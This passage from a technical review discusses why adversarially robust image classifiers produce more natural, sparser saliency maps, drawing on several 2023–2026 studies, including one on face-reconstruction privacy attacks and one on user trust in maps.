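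Etmann's team used double backpropagation to train 16 networks on MNIST and several ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, varying the strength of the penalty. Across the networks for each dataset, median alignment rose with median distance to the boundary, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images further from the boundary also had better-aligned gradients, but within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. So for photographs, the theory helps to explain why gradients differ between networks, but not why, within one network, some photographs resemble their gradients more than others do.

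### Removing slopes that accuracy does not need

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look instead at the directions in which a network becomes less sensitive. At each image, they split the gradient into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that, for very small random noise,

(squared output change from off-manifold noise) / (squared output change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

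with the output changes averaged over the noise. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, both sides equal 16/25. Being insensitive off the manifold and having a gradient that lies along it are therefore the same property. The theorem doesn't explain why training would produce it.

Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient penalty into two parts, one for slopes along the data manifold and one for slopes off it. Shrinking the slopes along the manifold makes it harder to fit the labels, but shrinking the slopes off it doesn't. In the function f = a + 50b, with b zero in all the data, any penalty would remove the slope of 50 in b before reducing the slope in a by much. This argument isn't a proof for deep networks, which may be unable to change the two kinds of slope independently.

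The team tested the idea on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and to many levels of robustness. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder. They measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction that makes an image more typical of real images. For this comparison, they used a similarity measure that agrees well with human judgements.

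Without a robustness penalty, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As the penalty grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed, and the gradients became more natural. With still stronger penalties, the networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold. Their accuracy then dropped sharply and their gradients became less natural again.

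This pattern fits the idea that moderate robust training mostly removes useless slopes. It also shows that more regularisation doesn't always make the gradients more natural. However, the measure of naturalness compares gradients with a model of real images, so a high score shows only that a gradient resembles image structure, not that it explains the prediction. The earlier experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret had the same problem, because a plain gradient penalty produced clear maps even without score matching.

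Srinivas and colleagues also try to explain why robust models ignore backgrounds. They call the pixels that carry information about the label the signal and the rest the distractor, and state that the best possible classifier has zero gradient with respect to the distractor. This is true if the distractor is also independent of the signal, but not in general. Suppressor variables, such as the heartbeat electrode that Haufe's team described, carry no information about the label by themselves, yet the ideal classifier still depends on them. The independence condition can fail in photographs, where the background may help a network correct for lighting.

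### Why L-infinity training makes maps sparse

The saliency maps of adversarially trained models often have a few large derivatives and many tiny ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the shape of the set of perturbations allowed in training. Training against L-infinity perturbations penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and L1 penalties favour solutions with many zeros.

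Training against L-infinity attacks can favor sparser weights than training against L2 attacks, as a small invented example shows. Suppose two input values carry the same signal s, with x₁ = s and x₂ = 0.5s, and a linear score has to equal s. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0), which drops the weaker one. An L-infinity attack of size ε can change the score by 1.2ε under the first solution but only by ε under the second, so L-infinity training favors the sparse solution. An L2 attack of the same size can change the score less under the solution that uses both inputs.

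Lunk's team prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (two-layer networks) and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Training minimises

average loss + average worst-case change in f + λ × (sum of squared weights) / 2

The worst-case change is the largest rise in the output f within the budget for an example of class 0, and the largest fall for an example of class 1. For the loss |f − y|, the first two terms together amount to adversarial training, while for cross-entropy the objective is closely related to it.

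The theorem concerns what happens as the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink. The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α, and ε must not shrink too quickly. For instance, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) will do. Then some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖* over the data + α × complexity of f

among all the functions with the lowest possible expected loss. The complexity of f is the smallest weight penalty with which a network of any width, even infinite, can represent it. So if several functions predict equally well, training chooses one with small gradients and low complexity. With an L-infinity budget, "small" refers to the L1 norm.

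How much the theorem tells us depends on how many functions tie for the lowest loss. It assumes that examples can occur everywhere in the input region, which rules out unused directions like b in f = a + 50b. Under this assumption, cross-entropy has a unique best function, so the L1 term has no effect on which function is chosen in the limit. With the loss |f − y|, ties occur only where both classes are equally likely. The simpler first-order argument is therefore more relevant to ordinary networks, which engineers train with a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, the L1 penalty can change the function even without a tie, though this raises the loss somewhat.

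Lunk's team illustrated the selection with two-dimensional data that include a central square where each label is 50% likely. After L-infinity training, parts of the boundary inside the square ran parallel to the axes, where one of the two derivatives is close to zero. After L2 training, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

For larger networks, they measured sparsity with the Hoyer score,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

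where d is the number of input values. It is 0 if all the derivatives have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero, and multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change it. Two-layer networks that learned to separate frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. They scored 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training on the team's own objective. These are modest values. A list of 3,072 normally distributed random numbers would score about 0.21, so "sparse" here doesn't mean that the map picks out a handful of pixels.

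The team also trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each budget, and measured existing ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. In both cases, networks trained with larger L-infinity budgets had gradients with smaller L1 norms and higher sparsity. Networks trained with a small budget were about as accurate on clean images as standard ones, but their gradients were smaller and sparser. Even in a robust ResNet50, very few derivatives were exactly zero, though most were much closer to zero than in the standard network.

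L2 training of the ResNet18 networks is the best test of the explanation. It made the networks more robust and reduced the L1 norm of their gradients, but the gradients' sparsity, measured by the Hoyer score, didn't rise and fell slightly with larger budgets. Changing the weight decay also had little effect on the score. So the sparsity comes from the kind of attack used in training rather than from robustness in general.

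Sparsity can't fully explain recognisable maps, because the gradients also became more natural in networks that Srinivas and colleagues adversarially trained with L2 attacks.

Lunk and colleagues expect their theory to extend to more classes and to some deep networks, but they haven't proved it. Their proof requires weight decay to stay as strong as the adversarial term, up to a constant factor. They also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the wrong classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball", and the robust networks' maps were sparse and structured for these classes too. A clear outline in the map for "hummingbird" therefore doesn't by itself show why the network predicted that class.

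### More convincing maps with similar deletion scores

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They also tested adversarially trained networks with an added step that blurs the activations of an early layer. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, and its last three columns describe the plain gradient.

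| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |

The sparsity measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when all the derivatives have the same size. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were also more stable than those of the standard networks, in that they changed less when the team added random noise to the images.

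Output instability is the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, and adversarial training increased it on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as maps changing while the output hardly changes. But adversarial training makes the logits change less under small perturbations, so the ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable. Blurring the activations clearly lowered the ratio on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

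The deletion score comes from the ROAD test, and a higher score suggests a more accurate ranking of the pixels. For the plain gradient, adversarial training raised the score slightly on CIFAR-10, lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette.

People noticed a much larger difference. The team showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for pictures from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without saying which network had produced them. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision. Their ratings averaged 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with blurring. Their trust in the classification, based on the map, averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 in the same order.

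On both datasets, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the standard ones. The students therefore gave higher trust ratings to the less accurate networks, based on maps whose deletion scores had barely changed. The deletion score is an imperfect measure, and scores from different networks are hard to compare. Still, the result shows how easily people can mistake a readable map for a faithful one. The positive DiffROAR scores and planted-patch experiments from Shah's team are better evidence that robust models' gradients rank pixels usefully.

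### Reconstructing faces from robust models

If robust models' gradients contain more recognisable features, an attacker might use them to learn private information about people in the training data. In a model inversion attack on a face classifier, the attacker follows the classifier's gradient to search an image generator's faces for one that the classifier assigns to a chosen person. The attack aims to reveal what the person looks like rather than to recover an exact training photograph.

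Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested undefended networks, adversarially trained networks and networks with nine privacy defences. They used the undefended networks and three of the defences to fit a formula that predicts reconstruction success from a network's accuracy on clean and attacked images. For the other defences and training methods it was meant to predict, the formula's fit (pseudo-R²) was 0.598 with the usual attack and scoring method, and 0.740 when they adapted the attack to each network and scored the reconstructed faces with an adversarially trained classifier.

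Whether a robust network appears to leak more or less than an undefended one can depend on which classifier scores the reconstructed faces. Under the usual attack on one set of celebrity photographs, a standard classifier recognised the right person in 82.3% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended network and 43.0% of those from a strongly robust one. An adversarially trained classifier recognised 46.3% and 90.1% of the same faces, respectively. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier's scores as the correct measure. A test with human viewers would help settle which set of faces is more recognisable.

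The study also shows that a picture of a network's gradients indicates little about what an attacker can extract. One network, defended with NegLS, had gradients that visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth. The standard attack succeeded 10.5% of the time against it, but an adapted version succeeded 69.2% of the time. Another defence, Trap-MID, produced gradients with much less facial structure, yet adapting the attack raised its success rate from 40.1% to 87.3%.

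### Explaining the original network

If a hospital finds its classifier's saliency maps unreadable and trains a robust version to get clearer ones, the new maps would describe the robust version rather than the original classifier. The standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks of Bhusal's team differ in accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 10.4% of the test images. Even where they agree, the standard network may use faint patterns that the robust one has learned to ignore. Gorton and Lewis measured less superposition in robust networks, so the two kinds of network may represent features differently.

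In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use robust models to explain a standard one without replacing it. They look for a recognisable change to an image that makes the standard classifier give a different answer. The method begins with a path of generated images from the original to an example of the other class. It then adjusts the path so the images change as little as possible from step to step, as measured by the hidden layers of robust models. Finally, it moves the end of the path closer to the original while keeping the standard classifier's new answer.

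Anyone can check how the standard classifier responds to the final image. But the robust models determine which changes count as small, and the method is designed to avoid the brittle changes to which the standard classifier is most sensitive. It can therefore show that a visible change is enough to alter the classifier's answer, but not that the classifier normally relies on that visible property rather than on a faint pattern that accompanies it.

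Replacing the network may still make sense if the robust version is accurate enough to use. The loss of accuracy varies with the budget and the dataset. Ilyas's team lost 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a small L2 budget. On ImageNette, adversarial training by Bhusal's team reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8% and raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%. Better robust models exist, including a CIFAR-10 network studied by Salvatore's team in 2026 that has 71% accuracy under attack. That network still fails on the other 29% of attacked images, so its gradients may still include slopes that an attacker can exploit.
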